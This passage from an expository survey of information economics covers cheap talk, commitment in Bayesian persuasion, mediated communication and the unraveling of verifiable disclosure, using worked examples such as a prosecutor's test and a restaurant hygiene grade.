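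Barton's condition covers any finite number of states and also allows for private tastes. It uses a graph that links each state to every message the sender uses in it. For typical receiver preferences, an equilibrium can survive some open range of small state-dependent changes exactly when this graph has no loop. The equilibrium with proof has three links and no loop, while the blurrier one has four links that form a loop. Barton's test is stricter than Steg and colleagues' test, which also admits some equilibria with loops, though these survive only if the state-dependence is close to a particular kind.

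### Empathy and a dislike of lying

In *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, an earlier version of the same work, Barton (2024) examines which ordinary motives make the sender's preferences depend on the state in the right way. Ill will is not one of them, because no equilibrium is persuasive if the sender even slightly wants the receiver to do badly. He could send each message just as often, but at random regardless of the state, which would leave his material payoff unchanged and make her decisions worse.

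With two states, a little empathy preserves the loop-free equilibria. The same holds with more states if the states and the receiver's actions have a natural order and the sender's messages follow it, as the broker's do. Without such an order, empathy can prevent communication altogether. In Barton's example, a salesperson earns more on a premium product than on a cheap one. The customer may need only the cheap product, need the premium one, or have no use for either. To be credible, a recommendation of the premium product has to be wrong often enough that the customer follows it only half the time, so the salesperson must sometimes recommend it to people who can use neither product, and not to people for whom the cheap one is enough. But the premium product does the most harm to people who can use neither, so a salesperson with any sympathy would steer them to the cheap one instead. No persuasive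 equilibrium remains, and the salesperson's sympathy can leave the customer worse off.

A dislike of lying also has mixed effects. In Barton's model, each message is a claim about the state, and all lies told in a given state lower the sender's payoff by the same small amount. The think tank's equilibrium still exists. If a lie lowers the think tank's payoff by c, the lawmaker passes reform 2 with probability (1 + c)/2 instead of 1/2, which exactly offsets the think tank's loss from lying when reform 1 is good. With more states, the equilibria generally require particular lies in particular states, and a sender who dislikes all lies equally has no reason to choose those lies over others. The only equilibria that remain are those in which only one message is ever a lie or the sender lies in only one state.

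### When the receiver has a hint of her own

Arieli and colleagues keep both players' preferences unchanged and give the receiver a very weak private signal about the state, which the sender cannot see. Suppose the lawmaker's hint points to the good reform 51 percent of the time. The think tank adjusts how often it lies so that her posterior is exactly 3/4 when it recommends reform 2 and her hint points to reform 1. In that case she passes reform 2 about 2 percent of the time, and when the hint agrees with the recommendation, she always passes it. If reform 1 is good, recommending reform 2 is still worth 1 to the think tank, so it is still willing to mix. If reform 2 is good, the recommendation is worth about 1.04. The hint therefore helps the think tank slightly, and this gain shrinks to zero as the hint becomes uninformative.

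This works because one message proves the state. Arieli and colleagues show that, with two states, the sender's best cheap-talk payoff survives all such weak signals only if one of his messages proves the state or he needs no communication to get that payoff. Their counterexample can be adapted to the think tank by adding a drastic version of reform 1, which gives the think tank −1 and which the lawmaker prefers once she is at least 90 percent sure that reform 1 is good. Proving that reform 1 is good would now give the think tank −1. It can still get 1 from cheap talk, but only if both messages leave her in doubt, so it must be indifferent between them in both states.

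If her hint has two possible values, the think tank can be indifferent between its two messages in both states only if they give it the same payoff for each value of the hint, because the values occur with different frequencies in the two states. Its best payoff from informative messages is then 0 when her hint points to reform 1 and 1 when it points to reform 2. If the hint points to each reform about equally often, the think tank gets about 1/2 on average. If nearly all hints point to reform 1, it gets close to 0, which is what it would get by saying nothing.

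In this modified example, the payoff of 1 passes the test of Steg and colleagues, because the lawmaker now has four actions with which to satisfy the two conditions. It fails Barton's test, because the graph has a loop, and it is not attainable once the lawmaker has the hint. Commitment removes the problem, since a committed sender does not have to be indifferent between his messages. Arieli and colleagues note that a weak private signal can only lower his payoff, and that the loss shrinks to zero as the signal becomes uninformative.

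## When commitment is worth something to the sender

Commitment is worth nothing to a sender who can already get his commitment payoff by cheap talk. Checking whether he can usually requires solving the cheap-talk game, which is often hard. Kamenica and Lin found a test that requires only his optimal policies under commitment. With finitely many states and actions, he gains from commitment exactly when he has to randomize to get his commitment payoff, meaning that no partitional policy, which always sends the same message in a given state, is optimal.

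The exceptions depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs, so they would have probability zero if every payoff were drawn at random from a continuous range.

### Why randomization and commitment go together

Suppose that one of the sender's best committed policies is partitional. The receiver then learns from each message that the state lies in a certain set. There are only finitely many such sets, so, barring a coincidence, she strictly prefers the action she takes after each message, and a small change in her posterior would not alter her choice.

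This lets the sender change his policy slightly without changing how the receiver responds. In any state, he could, with a small probability, send another of the messages he uses instead of the prescribed one. If he preferred the action that message produces in that state, the change would raise his payoff, which is impossible because his policy is already the best available. In every state, therefore, the prescribed message leads to the action he likes best among those his messages produce. He would follow the policy even without commitment, so it is a cheap-talk equilibrium.

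The prosecutor does have a use for the slack. A perfect test is partitional and leaves the judge certain after either result, so the prosecutor can let the test implicate some innocent defendants without losing any convictions. He does this until the test implicates 3/7 of innocent defendants, when a guilty result leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting and no slack remains. He randomizes because he wants to report innocent defendants as guilty, and he needs commitment for the same reason. Commitment would still help him if randomization were banned, because he would order the perfect test and win 30 percent of his cases, whereas cheap talk would win him none.

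For the other direction, suppose a cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender his commitment payoff, which is the most he can get. If the receiver randomized between two actions after some message, she would have to be indifferent between them. The sender would have to be indifferent too, since otherwise she could break the tie in his favour and give him more than his commitment payoff. But Kamenica and Lin show that, coincidences aside, he could then split the message into two that keep her indifferent but give him a strict preference after each, and he would gain. So the receiver does not randomize. The sender is not indifferent between different actions in any state, so if he sends several messages in one state, they must all lead to the same action. He can merge them, and the resulting strategy is partitional.

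One exception is a judge who convicts only when she is certain of guilt. The prosecutor's best test is then perfectly accurate and uses no randomization, yet commitment still raises his conviction rate from zero to 30 percent. The slack argument fails because she is indifferent at a posterior of exactly 1, so even the smallest dishonesty would lose him every conviction. If she instead convicts at 0.999, the theorem applies again, and his best test wins a conviction with probability 0.3/0.999, or 30.03 percent. Randomizing now adds only 0.03 percentage points, while commitment adds 30. The theorem therefore establishes whether commitment has any value, but the gain from randomizing does not indicate the size of the gain from commitment.

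Conversely, in another of Kamenica and Lin's examples, randomizing doubles a committed sender's payoff although commitment itself is worth nothing. By coincidence, the sender is indifferent at the same belief at which the receiver switches actions, so his value function has no jumps. Elliot Lipnowski had shown in 2020 that commitment is worthless in any finite game with this property. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, extends the result to a wider class of problems, including some in which a principal sets rules for an agent.

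### Schools that grade identical students differently

Kamenica and Lin apply the theorem to a school whose grades are messages to employers. An attribute of a student is relevant if an employer values it or if the school's benefit from placing the student depends on it. Grading is fair if students with the same relevant attributes always get the same grade.

A school that grades at its discretion engages in cheap talk. It can instead bind itself with a public policy. The University of Chicago's law school fixes the share of students who receive certain grades, and its business school caps the average grade in a course at B+. Full commitment is worth at least as much to a school as any such policy. So if any of these policies improves on discretion, full commitment does too, and the school's ideal policy must randomize.

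The school can do this without randomizing. Suppose 30 of its 100 students are strong, employers hire anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be strong, and the school wants as many students hired as possible. These numbers match the prosecutor example. The best policy gives an A to all 30 strong students and to 30 of the 70 weak ones, whom the school can pick by any attribute that employers don't care about. The other 40 weak students get a lower grade, even though they are identical in every relevant respect to the weak students who got an A.

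The theorem describes the grading scheme the school would choose if it could commit to any scheme. A school that can fix only the distribution of grades might choose differently. Kamenica and Lin prove that such a school also prefers to grade unfairly if its preferences are supermodular, which here means that it gains more from a better placement when the student is stronger. They leave the general case open. They also assume that each employer sees only one applicant's grade, because an employer who saw them all could check the distribution.

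A grade cap alone does not show that a school has unfair intentions. The model treats the school and its professors as one sender, but a real cap may exist to stop professors from giving high grades just to avoid complaints, as Kamenica and Lin acknowledge.

### When cheap talk itself needs randomization

A second theorem is that, coincidences aside, a sender who has to randomize to get his best cheap-talk equilibrium payoff would gain from commitment. This follows from the argument above, because any cheap-talk equilibrium that gave him the commitment payoff could be replaced by a partitional one with the same payoff.

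The think tank is an example. Its cheap-talk payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it could not randomize, so it should value commitment, and it does. (A sender with state-independent preferences is a special case that random payoffs would almost never produce, but Kamenica and Lin prove separately that both theorems hold for such senders. They also show that commitment is worthless to a sender of this kind only if he can get his commitment payoff by saying nothing.)

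A sender can gain from commitment even when randomization doesn't help him in cheap talk. The prosecutor, for example, gets no convictions by cheap talk whether or not he randomizes, but he gains a great deal from commitment.

### How often commitment is worthless

Commitment is worthless to the sender in enough cases for these theorems to matter. It is worthless when the two sides' interests coincide, because the sender can simply tell the truth, and when they are exactly opposed, because he prefers to reveal nothing. Kamenica and Lin show that there are many other cases. With |A| actions, commitment has no value for at least 1/|A|^|A| of all preference profiles, whatever the prior and the number of states. As the number of states grows, the share converges to that figure, which is a quarter for two actions, about 4 percent for three and 0.4 percent for four.

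The formula comes from a simple conversation in which the sender names the action he wants in each state and the receiver decides whether to comply. She complies if that action is best for her on average over the states in which he would ask for it. If her payoffs are random, each of the |A| actions is equally likely to be her best one given the request, so she accepts any given request with probability 1/|A| and all |A| of them with probability 1/|A|^|A|. When she accepts them all, he gets his favourite action in every state, so commitment can't help him. The share can be larger when there are few states, because he may never ask for some actions.

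With many states, commitment is almost never worthless unless the sender can get his favourite action in every state without it. This is because each action is very likely to be the one both sides like best in some state. A committed sender would therefore induce every action, and he can do so without commitment only if he gets his favourite in each state. The share of cases in which commitment is worthless converges quickly as the number of states grows. With two actions and 20 states, Kamenica and Lin's bounds already put it between 25 and 26 percent.

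In an earlier version of the paper, Kamenica and Lin state the result for payoffs drawn independently from any continuous distributions. Payoffs in real conflicts of interest are not independent draws, so the one-quarter figure does not estimate how often commitment is worthless in practice. Commitment can also be worthless when the receiver is poorly informed. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.7, the judge would grant the prosecutor's request to convict everyone and would learn nothing.

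### Why the biased adviser is not a counterexample

The theorem does not cover the head of department with a bias of 0.08, because the receiver can choose any number between 0 and 1. Any change in her posterior, however small, changes her action, so he never has any slack. His case therefore does not contradict the theorem, even though he gains from commitment and would reveal every state under it, which takes no randomization.

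Kamenica and Lin illustrate this with a simpler example. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, losses are quadratic as before, and the adviser's bias is more than 1/2, so in state 0 he would rather the receiver believe the state is 1. Suppose the bias is 0.6 and the receiver can choose any action from 0 to 1. An adviser who can commit reveals the state and loses 0.36. With cheap talk, he can convey nothing and loses 0.61.

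Now suppose the receiver can choose only multiples of 0.1. If the sender misreports each state 5 percent of the time, her posterior is 0.05 after one message and 0.95 after the other. At 0.05 she is indifferent between 0 and 0.1, and at 0.95 between 0.9 and 1. She takes the higher action each time, and his loss falls to 0.35. His best policy now randomizes, as the theorem requires. With a finer grid, he misreports less and gains less from misreporting. In the limit he is completely honest, but commitment is still worth about 0.25 to him.

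The number of states has to be finite as well. If the state varies continuously and there are finitely many actions, a committed sender never needs to randomize, because he can use fine details of the state in place of a coin toss, much as the school uses irrelevant attributes. But he may still value commitment.

### Computing what commitment is worth

The test is useful because the commitment problem is easy to solve. Let x be the share of guilty defendants that the prosecutor's test implicates, and y the share of innocent ones. The prosecutor maximizes 0.3x + 0.7y subject to 0.3x ≥ 0.7y, which keeps the judge willing to convict. The solution is x = 1 and y = 3/7. More states and actions add unknowns, one for each action he might recommend in each state, but the objective and constraints stay linear, and computers solve even large linear programs quickly.

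Cheap talk is much harder to solve. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, prove that even approximating the sender's best equilibrium payoff is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Deciding whether the sender can do better than babbling is also NP-hard. They attribute the difficulty to the combination of two requirements. In each state the sender may send only messages that are best for him in that state, and he chooses only among messages that the equilibrium already uses. Linear programming could be adapted to handle either requirement alone.

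No simple formula, like the height of an envelope, is therefore likely to give the best cheap-talk payoff for senders in general. The proof rules out fast methods that always come within 1/113,792 of the best payoff when payoffs run from 0 to 1, but it does not rule out much coarser approximations, which would often be good enough. Babichenko and colleagues also give fast methods for games with two actions and for games with any fixed number of states, and a fast method already existed for state-independent preferences. Outside these cases, it can be hard to calculate how much commitment is worth even when it is easy to show that it has value.

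### A mediator who has to take the sender's word

A sender with full commitment applies a rule to the true state. A sender might instead have a mediator, such as a trade association or a computer program, that follows a published rule but cannot check what the sender reports. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) studies this case for senders with state-independent preferences.

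In their example, a seller lists a product on a platform. Suppose it is a laptop that suits either gamers or designers, with a 1/6 probability that it suits designers. Two gamers and one designer are interested, and each will buy if the probability that it suits them is at least 1/3. With no information, only the two gamers buy, and cheap talk cannot improve on that. With full commitment, the seller averages 2.5 sales, because he can sometimes announce that the laptop might suit either group, which persuades the designer to buy without losing the gamers. If the platform relied on his word, he would always make whichever report led to this announcement most often. The platform can prevent that with the following rule.

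| Seller's report | Announces "gamers" (2 sales) | Announces "either" (3 sales) | Announces "designers" (1 sale) | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits gamers | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Suits designers | 0 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 2.25 |

Both reports give him the same average, so he may as well tell the truth. Announcing "designers" is risky because it loses him both gamers, and this keeps him from falsely claiming that the laptop suits designers.

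Corrao and Dai express the difference between cheap talk, mediation and full commitment in statistical terms. In cheap talk, the sender's payoff must be the same after every message. Under mediation, it can vary across messages but must be uncorrelated with the receiver's posterior, since otherwise one report would give the sender a higher expected payoff than another. Full commitment removes both conditions.

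They prove that if a sender's preferences don't depend on the state and he does better with commitment than with cheap talk, a mediator can't give him the full commitment payoff. Starting from any mediated rule, one can make each message more or less likely in proportion to how far its payoff lies above or below the average. Because payoffs and posteriors are uncorrelated under mediation, the average posterior stays at the prior, so a committed sender could produce the new distribution. This raises his payoff unless every message was worth the same to him, in which case cheap talk would have given him the same payoff as the mediator. Part of the value of commitment therefore comes from applying the rule to the true state rather than to the sender's report. The result can fail when the sender's preferences depend on the state.

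Often a mediator does not help. It can help only if an unfavourable message moves the receiver's belief further from the prior than the favourable message does, as "designers" does for the seller. The prosecutor has no such message, because a stronger belief in guilt never hurts him, so a mediator that relied on what he told it would get him no convictions.

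## Why provable evidence tends to come out, and when it does not

The prosecutor can convict every guilty defendant if he has proof, though his word alone gains him nothing. The reasoning took one step because there were only two kinds of defendant, but it also works with any number of quality levels. If everyone knows that a seller has evidence, and he can stay silent but cannot lie, he ends up revealing everything.

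*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller with a strong incentive to mislead, a monopolist with a new product whose customers have never dealt with him and never will again. In one example, he sells closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. He may leave a box unlabelled or state a minimum, such as "at least six apples", but he may not overstate the number. A buyer who reads "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". She assumes that an unlabelled box is empty.

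### Unraveling one grade at a time

Suppose an inspector gives a restaurant a hygiene grade from 1 to 5, and customers think each grade equally likely. The owner can hang the certificate in the window or leave it in a drawer. Customers estimate the grade as its average given what they see, and the owner wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

| Grades that stay silent | Customers' estimate after silence | Best silent grade, which gains by showing |
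|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

When owners with different grades hide their certificates, the best grade among them is above their average, so its owner would rather show his. That lowers the average of the rest, and the owner with the next-best grade then shows his certificate too. Only an owner with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing his, so customers can infer his grade when he doesn't. Grossman stresses that customers don't need to have watched this happen. They can work it out from the owners' incentives the first time they see a window without a certificate.

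*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a shorter proof using the averaging rule. A salesman can always prove what he knows, so in equilibrium no salesman gets a lower estimate than his evidence justifies. The buyer's estimates must average to her prior estimate, so no salesman can get a higher one either.

If equilibrium requires only mutual best responses, Milgrom's sales game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reveals nothing. But the buyer would then have to ignore even conclusive proof if he showed it to her. Milgrom rules this out by requiring her to act in her own interest after every report, including those she did not expect. The same requirement does not rule out babbling in cheap talk, where an unexpected message proves nothing.

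Grossman's interest was in whether the law should force sellers to disclose. If unraveling works, a ban on lying is enough.

### What the argument takes for granted

The restaurant example assumes that customers know the owner has a certificate, that showing it is free, that each grade has its own certificate, that every owner wants a higher estimate, and that customers are skeptical when the window is empty. Unraveling can fail when any of these assumptions is false.

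Evidence may be too coarse to prove everything that matters. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, describes a job applicant who may be a financial analyst, an accountant or unskilled. A degree proves that he is skilled but not in which field, so the firm has only his word for the field. He prefers a finance job to an accounting job whatever his training, which puts him in the same position as the think tank with two reforms. In the best equilibrium, accountants claim to be analysts half the time, and the firm acts on the claim half the time.

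Grossman proposed warranties for goods whose quality nobody can prove cheaply. A car maker may be unable to show that a car is well built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the maker can offer a warranty against breakdowns. If the maker offers less than full cover, risk-averse buyers conclude that he expects to gain at their expense, and they do not buy.

A sender may also want some receivers to underestimate him. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith describes a firm with evidence of strong demand for its product. Disclosing the evidence would please investors but might attract competitors, so a firm that stays silent does not necessarily have weak demand.

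The example also assumes that the seller gains whenever customers' estimate of quality rises, which may not hold if they have only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies this case. In a simplified version, quality is uniform on [0,1], the buyer buys if she expects at least 0.75, and the seller cares only about making the sale. Suppose he proves only that quality is at least 0.5 whenever that is true. Her estimate is then 0.75, so he sells half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if he always proved the exact quality. A seller with quality 0.9 could prove it, but she is already buying, so he gains nothing by doing so. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, but this one gives the seller as much as commitment would.

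### When the sender may have nothing to show

Milgrom admitted that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping this assumption but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped it to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further. In these models, investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager has bad news or no news.

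Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, give a small example. A professor asks a dean for a raise, and the dean wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30, such as a rejected paper. Those with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence keep quiet, and the dean pays everyone who keeps quiet (0.50 × 60 + 0.25 × 30)/0.75 = 50. Unraveling stops because a professor worth 30 prefers 50, and the professors with nothing to show, who would like to separate themselves from him, have no means of doing it. They lose 10 each. (The dean could not do better by fixing a pay scale in advance.)

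When quality is continuous, the sender uses a threshold to decide whether to disclose. Suppose quality is uniform on [0,1] and the sender has proof of it with probability q, regardless of its level. A sender with proof shows it when quality is above what the receiver would estimate after silence, and hides it when quality is below. The threshold T therefore equals that estimate.

Silence comes from senders without proof, who have probability 1 − q and average quality 1/2, and from senders hiding quality below T, who have probability qT and average quality T/2. So

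T = [(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT].

Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q))/q.

The probability of silence, (1 − q) + qT, then simplifies to √(1 − q).

| Chance of having proof, q | Threshold, T | How often the sender is silent | Share of silent senders who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
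| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As q approaches 1, the threshold falls to 0 and full unraveling returns, but slowly. If only 1 percent of senders lack proof, the 9 percent of the rest whose evidence is least favorable can still stay silent, because the receiver cannot tell them apart from senders who have no proof. Altogether, 10 percent of senders are then silent.

When the sender stays silent, the receiver is as skeptical as the facts allow. As Smith notes, no other pattern of withholding would leave her with a lower estimate after silence. She still can't assume the worst, because some silent senders have no evidence. Her estimate is the same whether those senders don't know the quality or know it but can't prove it.

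Outside news can expose a sender who has been hiding something. Jung and Kwon point out that when investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may respond by releasing information he had withheld, to show that things are less bad than they fear.

### When proof costs money

Disclosure can also cost the sender money, because he has to pay an auditor or because competitors will read what he publishes. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia introduced such costs in the early 1980s. Suppose every sender has proof and showing it costs c. A sender at the threshold T is indifferent between disclosing, which gets him T − c, and staying silent, which gets him the receiver's estimate of the silent senders. In the uniform case, that estimate is T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth stay silent and the receiver values them at 0.1. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody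 discloses.

A small disclosure cost keeps much less evidence hidden than a small doubt about whether the sender has proof. With a cost of 0.01, the worst 2 percent of cases stay hidden, compared with the worst 9 percent when one sender in a hundred lacks proof.

Disclosure costs also leave the sender worse off on average than if he could promise never to disclose. By the averaging rule, the receiver's estimate averages 0.5 whatever he shows her. At c = 0.1, he therefore pays the cost four times in five without raising her average estimate. Without a binding promise, he still discloses when his quality is high, because silence would lead her to underestimate it.

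In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has many pieces of evidence, but the buyer can absorb only a few. He shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes the others are no better than the worst one he showed.

Smith thinks disclosure costs better explain withholding when managers plainly have the information, as when firms black out parts of contracts they have to file. Doubt about what managers know fits drug trials better, since outsiders cannot tell when the results will arrive. Neither explanation accounts for how often managers volunteer bad news. Smith suggests they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming.

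### Readers who take silence at face value

Skepticism is the condition that depends most on the receiver, and it does not always hold in the laboratory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had subjects play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

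That qualification about feedback matters, because outside a laboratory people often never learn what a silent sender knew.

In the uniform example, suppose that every sender has proof and disclosure is free, but a share n of readers are naive and keep their estimate at 0.5 when the sender is silent. The other readers reason correctly, and the sender cares about the average estimate. The threshold then satisfies T = n/2 + (1 − n)T/2, so T = n/(1 + n). If one reader in ten is naive, senders with quality below about 0.09 stay silent. The threshold is the same when all readers are skeptical and one sender in a hundred lacks proof.

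An outsider who saw only which evidence came out could hardly tell these two cases apart, but the harm is different. In Dye's model, the receiver's estimate after silence is right on average. Here, the naive readers estimate the silent senders at 0.5, when those senders' true average is below 0.05. If many buyers read silence this way, Grossman's case against compulsory disclosure is much weaker, because a ban on lying does not help those buyers.

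### The biased adviser with proof

The head of department from the budget example, who always wants 0.08 more than his department needs, could convey only three coarse categories by cheap talk. If he can prove the need, and the receiver knows that he can, he reveals it exactly and her loss falls from 0.0263 to zero. If he stays silent, she grants what she estimates the department needs, so he prefers to prove any need above that estimate. Only departments that need no more than the estimate would stay silent, and their average need would be below it unless they all needed the same amount, so the silence unravels as before. The argument works for any positive bias.

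Now suppose that he has the figure only nine times in ten, and otherwise knows no more than she does. If he stays silent, she sets the budget at about 0.385. When he has the figure, he hides needs between about 0.225 and 0.385. He reveals smaller needs because a budget of 0.385 would exceed his ideal by more than the true figure falls short of it. Her loss is about 0.011, and nearly 0.010 of that comes from cases in which he had no figure to report.

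His bias now matters, because it determines how far he exploits her doubt about whether he has proof. If he wanted as much money as possible whatever the need, he would hide everything below 0.24 and her loss would be about 0.019, which is still less than she loses to the mildly biased adviser who can only talk. In cheap talk, a bias destroys information even when she knows exactly what it is, whereas with a sender who may have proof, it does so only if she doubts whether he has it.

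## When evidence can stand in for the sender's commitment

A seller whose customer buys if expected quality is at least 0.75 does as well with proof alone as he would with commitment. A prosecutor does worse with proof alone, winning 30 percent of his cases instead of the 60 percent he could win by committing to a test. In both cases, the sender wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the state, and the receiver has two options. The difference is that the seller can prove any quality between 0 and 1, while the prosecutor can prove only "guilty" or "innocent".

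In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang consider a sender whose preferences do not depend on the state and whose receiver has finitely many actions. They show that the sender can get his commitment payoff with evidence alone if and only if some optimal commitment policy meets two conditions. The policy must be deterministic, meaning that the receiver takes one particular action for certain in each state. It must also give the sender, in every state, at least what he would get by proving that state.

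The prosecutor's policy fails the first condition because it gets 3/7 of innocent defendants convicted and the rest acquitted. Without commitment, he would try to get them all convicted, since anything he can truthfully say about one innocent defendant he can say about all. The judge could make him indifferent between messages by convicting only some of the time, but he would then win fewer cases than under commitment, where she convicts whenever she is indifferent.

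### How finer evidence restores the 60 percent

In a 2022 version of *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova lets guilt vary continuously, distributed uniformly on [0,1]. The judge wants to convict anyone above 0.7, which again describes 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor says "at least 0.4" whenever that is true. Half of the defendants above 0.4 are also above 0.7, so the judge's posterior is 0.5 and she convicts. The prosecutor therefore wins 60 percent of his cases. He cannot make the claim about a defendant at 0.3, and he gains nothing by being more specific about one at 0.9. If he said "at least 0.35", the judge would assume the true figure was 0.35 and acquit.

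Fairly coarse evidence can also bring the prosecutor close to a 60 percent conviction rate. Suppose the judge cares only about guilt or innocence, but evidence can sort innocent defendants into groups of equal size. The prosecutor can then say "guilty or in group A" if that is true of the defendant and group A is no larger than the guilty group.

| Provable groups of innocent defendants | Groups he can pool with the guilty | Conviction rate |
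|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 30% |
| 2 | none | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 53% |
| 7 | 3 | 60% |

If the innocent defendants are split into two equal groups, each group contains 35 of every 100 defendants, which is too many to pool with the 30 who are guilty. Titova and Zhang prove that when the receiver has two actions, the sender's shortfall from the commitment payoff is smaller than the probability of the most likely state. The shortfall is large in the original example because innocence is a single state with probability 0.7.

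The sender can distinguish among innocent defendants by details that affect neither side's payoff. Titova and Zhang add such details to the model as labels that the sender can prove. Suppose all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones were in town on the night of the crime. When the prosecutor proves that a defendant was in town, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.5, and the judge convicts. The prosecutor does not have to randomize, because chance has already determined which innocent defendants were in town and so which ones he can accuse. A school does the same when it uses an irrelevant attribute to choose which weak students get an A.

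The judge is worse off with this finer evidence, because the cruder kind led the prosecutor to reveal everything.

### When the sender would rather prove the truth

With two actions, the second condition can always be met, because some optimal policy gives the sender his preferred action in every state where revealing the truth would. With three actions, this may not be possible. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, quality is uniform on [0,1], and a buyer takes a product if she expects quality of at least 0.5 and adds an extra if she expects at least 0.75. The seller earns 1 if she buys both and p if she buys only the product.

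If p is 0.5, a committed seller would sell the product alone at qualities from 0.31 to 0.69. He would sell the bundle at qualities above 0.69 and from 0.25 to 0.31, which brings the average quality for the bundle down to exactly 0.75. No seller who is supposed to sell the product alone could prove a quality of 0.75, so the policy is an equilibrium without commitment.

If p is 0.6, selling the product alone is more attractive, and the committed seller would do it at qualities from 0.17 to 0.83. But a seller with quality 0.8 could prove it and sell the bundle instead, so evidence cannot support this policy. In the best equilibrium, he sells the product alone only at qualities from 0.25 to 0.75. He then averages 0.609, compared with 0.6125 under commitment and 0.40 if he always revealed the quality. The condition fails in this example, but he loses less than 1 percent of his profit.

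*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies senders who never gain by revealing everything. Its main example is a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much he values her good before she sets the price. If he proves that his valuation is 0.7, she charges 0.7 and he gains nothing.

Suppose a buyer's valuation is uniform on [0,1] and production is free. Without information, the monopolist charges 0.5 and the buyer gains 0.125 on average. Now suppose the buyer proves only whether his valuation is above or below 0.5. The monopolist still charges 0.5 if it is above but only 0.25 if it is below, so his average gain rises to 0.156. If he offers any other proof, she assumes the highest valuation it allows and charges that, so he has no reason to offer it. With commitment he could gain 0.25 on average, and proofs based on more elaborate groupings of valuations can bring him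 as close to that as he likes without it.

The theorem of Ali and colleagues is broader than this. Under its conditions, equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any pair of sender and receiver payoffs that an information structure could produce. The theorem requires that there be no gain from full revelation. Among the types that can send any given message, there must also be a worst-case type that none of the others would want to imitate. The receiver's best responses must meet a continuity condition, and the sender's possible types must be either continuous or numerous and individually unlikely.

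With only two types, the buyer faces the same problem as the prosecutor. Suppose his valuation is 2 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. A committed buyer would pool two-thirds of the high valuations with the low ones, which would be just enough to persuade the monopolist to charge 1. Without commitment, every high-valuation buyer would join the pool, so the monopolist would charge 2 and the buyer would gain nothing.

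### When the sender gathers the evidence in secret

These senders start out with their evidence, whereas the sender in Arieli and Stewart's model begins as ignorant as the receiver and designs his own experiments. Only he knows how many experiments he can run, what they are and how they turn out. He may show any or none of the results, but he cannot falsify them.

In one example, a product is good with probability 1/2, and the receiver adopts it if her posterior probability that it is good is at least 3/4. A committed firm would use a test that passes every good product and a third of bad ones, and the receiver would adopt two-thirds of the time. That test does not work if the firm can secretly repeat it. With two tries, a bad product passes at least once with probability 5/9, so a receiver who sees one pass has a posterior of only 0.64 and does not adopt.

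The firm solves this by using a stricter test. Suppose it can always run one test, and after each test it has an even chance of being able to run another. It chooses a test that only 20 percent of bad products pass, repeats it as often as it can and shows a pass if it gets one. A single pass, taken at face value, would imply a posterior of 0.83. But the receiver knows that the firm may be hiding failures. A bad product passes at least once with probability

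1 − (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8² + 0.125 × 0.8³ + …) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3,

which is the false-positive rate of the committed firm's test. Her posterior is therefore 3/4, and the firm again wins adoption two-thirds of the time. If it could run ten tests on average instead of two, it would need a test that fewer than 5 percent of bad products pass.

Arieli and Stewart prove that this works generally if the receiver has a punishing action. Such an action, which may be a random choice among actions, is best for her at some belief, and in every state the sender likes it no better than the actions she would take under his commitment policy. She takes it whenever he shows her something unexpected, such as the result of a more lenient test. If the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, the action he likes least among those his commitment policy induces is always a punishing action. For the firm,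 this is non-adoption.

If the sender's preferences depend on the state, the receiver may have no action that deters him from withholding evidence. In one example, the sender prefers adoption when the product is bad and non-adoption when it is good. If he has a spare experiment, he can use it to learn the state and then stay silent about good products. The receiver cannot deter him because silence gets him the outcome he wants.

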